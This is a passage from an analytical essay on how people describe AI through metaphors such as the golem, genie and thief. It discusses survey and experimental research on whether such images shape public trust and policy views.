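The name also does not appear in Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026), a podcast about a documentary in which Harris and Raskin both appear. Ted Tremper, one of the film's producers, recalled that his colleague Daniel Kwan had sent him "The A.I. Dilemma" and explained its main idea. The "race to intimacy" had stayed with Tremper. Harris and Raskin said that since giving the talk they had wanted a film that would do for AI what *The Day After*, a 1983 television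 drama about nuclear war, had done for the bomb.

Kwan himself compared AI to a birth. Both directors were expecting their first child, and the film sets their story beside that of humanity "collectively birthing something new". Like the golem, this image includes a maker, but it doesn't suggest that the maker can undo the creation. A podcast is evidence only of what its speakers remember and want to promote, and the film includes about 40 other people. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* opens with a starker line from Harris about friends working on AI risk who think that "their kids won't see high school".

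In April 2026 Tristan Harris told the podcaster Sam Harris how the original talk came about. In the transcript by The Singju Post (2026), he sums up the talk as an attempt to predict the future from companies' incentives, and does not mention the coinage. He calls the software behind social media a "baby AI", compares the engineers who contacted him in January 2023 to people inside the Manhattan Project, and likens humanity's position to the marshmallow test, in which a child who can wait gets a second sweet.

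Harris repeatedly changed his images but kept the same argument about races and incentives. The golem name needed explaining and had little to do with incentives, which he chose to talk about three years later.

### What people say AI is like

Research on these images has grown quickly, with dozens of papers by late 2025. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) covers several attempts to classify the images, including Maas's. A week later, the same blog compared the new work with a list it had drawn up in August 2024 (Making Science Public, 2025). Most of the images on that list, such as the crystal ball, the oracle and the digital assistant, expressed wonder or usefulness, but the range of images had since shifted. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) describes another collection, gathered over a year from journalism, academic writing, social media and conversation,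 that runs from Swiss Army knives to digital gods.

Collections like these show which images writers use. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues instead asked members of the American public to complete the sentence "AI is like". In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. This produced 11,790 usable answers. They call the sample nationally representative, but in some months fewer than one respondent in 50 was 65 or older, an age group that makes up more than a fifth of American adults.

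Software sorted the answers by similarity of meaning, and the researchers merged the results into 20 groups. The largest groups were brains and tools such as calculators, at 10 per cent each, followed by search engines at 9 per cent. Genies, wizards and fortune-tellers together made up 4 per cent. Other characters from folklore and fairy tales appeared in 78 answers, about one in 150, and several of the printed examples are fairy godmothers.

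One of the printed answers compares AI to a golem. The respondent thought the comparison "extremely accurate" because a golem imitates life but has none of its own and is "animated by the will and desires of its creator". The same respondent added that "it will inevitably turn on its creator and destroy them", but a thing with no will of its own has no obvious reason to turn on anybody. Harris and Raskin ran into the same difficulty. Another person, without mentioning the golem, compared AI to a piece of clay "molded by multiple hands", which describes training on millions of people's writing better than the golem does.

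The study is some evidence that few Americans think of golems when they think of AI. It is weaker evidence about how much they fear it, because Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", and someone terrified of AI could still answer that it works like a calculator. The survey started in May 2023, after the talk and its video had come out, so it can't show whether either changed people's answers.

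Cheng and colleagues scored each answer for how human, warm and competent it made AI sound. For the first score, a language model compared how likely "he" or "she" was to replace "AI" in a sentence with how likely "it" was. "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counted as humanlike. A golem would be hard to score this way, since storytellers use both "he" and "it". For warmth and competence, they measured how close an answer's wording was to lists of words that people associate with each quality.

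Over the period, the share of humanlike answers rose by 34 per cent and warmth by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine, so warnings about monsters went against the trend.

On average, 19 of the 20 groups scored as both warm and competent, while the thief scored as competent but cold. People who called AI a genie were mostly thinking of its powers, not the wish that goes wrong. This suggests that an audience can adopt a figure from a cautionary tale, such as the golem, without thinking of the tale's warning. The scores are rough, however. The software rated the complaint "It grinds my gears" as warm. Errors like this may cancel out over hundreds of answers, but they make the score of any single answer hard to trust.

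Women and non-binary people chose genies more often than men did, non-white respondents more often than white ones, and people under 38 more often than older people. A speaker who uses one creature for everybody probably reaches some listeners better than others.

### Do metaphors change minds?

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether people trusted AI and were willing to use it. Respondents' age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI, along with the survey date, accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor added 3 percentage points, and the scores for humanness, warmth and competence added another 6. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less.

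This does not show that the metaphors caused the trust. Somebody whose drawings went into a training set without permission may distrust AI first and call it a thief afterwards. Everyone also answered the metaphor question first, which could have influenced their later answers, and Cheng and colleagues say they can't establish cause and effect from their data. They asked about trust and use, but a person can use ChatGPT every day and still want the government to regulate it.

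To test whether an image changes opinions, researchers have to give different images to different people. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2011, some participants read about crime described as a beast and others about crime described as a virus. Maas reports that those who read about a beast recommended law and order, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Cheng and colleagues describe this line of research as showing that the virus made people favour rehabilitation over punishment. Maas is more cautious, noting that most of those who read about a virus still chose law and order, though by a smaller majority than those who read about a beast.

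*Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment in which Khadpe and colleagues introduced people to a chatbot using metaphors that made it sound more or less warm and more or less competent. The more competent the metaphor made the chatbot sound, the less people wanted to adopt it or cooperate with it. Warm metaphors made people cooperate more and talk to it for longer, but had no significant effect on whether they meant to adopt it. The researchers didn't attribute the result to fear, at least in Gupta's account. Still, if metaphors that promise a lot put people off, a name that advertises a program's astonishing abilities might make them warier of it.

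Gupta and colleagues also give an example of the harm a wrong idea of a chatbot can do outside the laboratory. In May 2023 a teacher at a Texas university pasted students' work into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, treated its answer as evidence and failed the students. ChatGPT has no record of what it has written for other people, and will even answer that it wrote passages from *Crime and Punishment*. One incident can't show how common the mistake is, but the harm here came as much from the teacher's wrong idea of the program as from the program itself.

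The effects on law and policy are harder to measure, though the stakes are clear. When artists sued the makers of image generators, their lawyers called the programs "sophisticated collage tools", which implies that the programs still contain the artists' pictures. People on the other side compared the programs to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture but keeps no copy. Maas notes that the collage comparison favours a finding of infringement, while the inspector comparison favours the companies. The golem could similarly influence an argument over who pays for damage, because it so clearly suggests that the maker is responsible.

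But a frightening image can also fail. Maas cites the argument that campaigners helped get blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines banned by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but had less success with the same approach to "killer robots". Killer robots were easy to picture, so a vivid image was evidently not enough.

None of these results measures how the word "golem" affects listeners. Cheng and colleagues collected people's metaphors without supplying any, the crime experiment used a beast and a virus, and Khadpe's team measured willingness to use a chatbot, not support for a law. The crime experiment makes a modest effect plausible, but it does not show the effect's size or even its direction, since a creature that its maker can switch off might calm people. The disappearance of "Gollem" does not prove that the word had no effect on the people who heard it, because they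 may have forgotten the word but stayed worried.

An experiment could settle much of this at a reasonable cost. Researchers could give one group a plain warning about AI, a second group the same warning with a golem in it, and a third group a version with an alien, then ask everyone whether companies should pay for the damage their models do. If half of the first group said yes and the golem raised this to 55 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or some 4,700 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Cheng and colleagues collected answers from about two and a half times as many people. A month later, the researchers could ask the same people which creature they remembered and whom they blamed.
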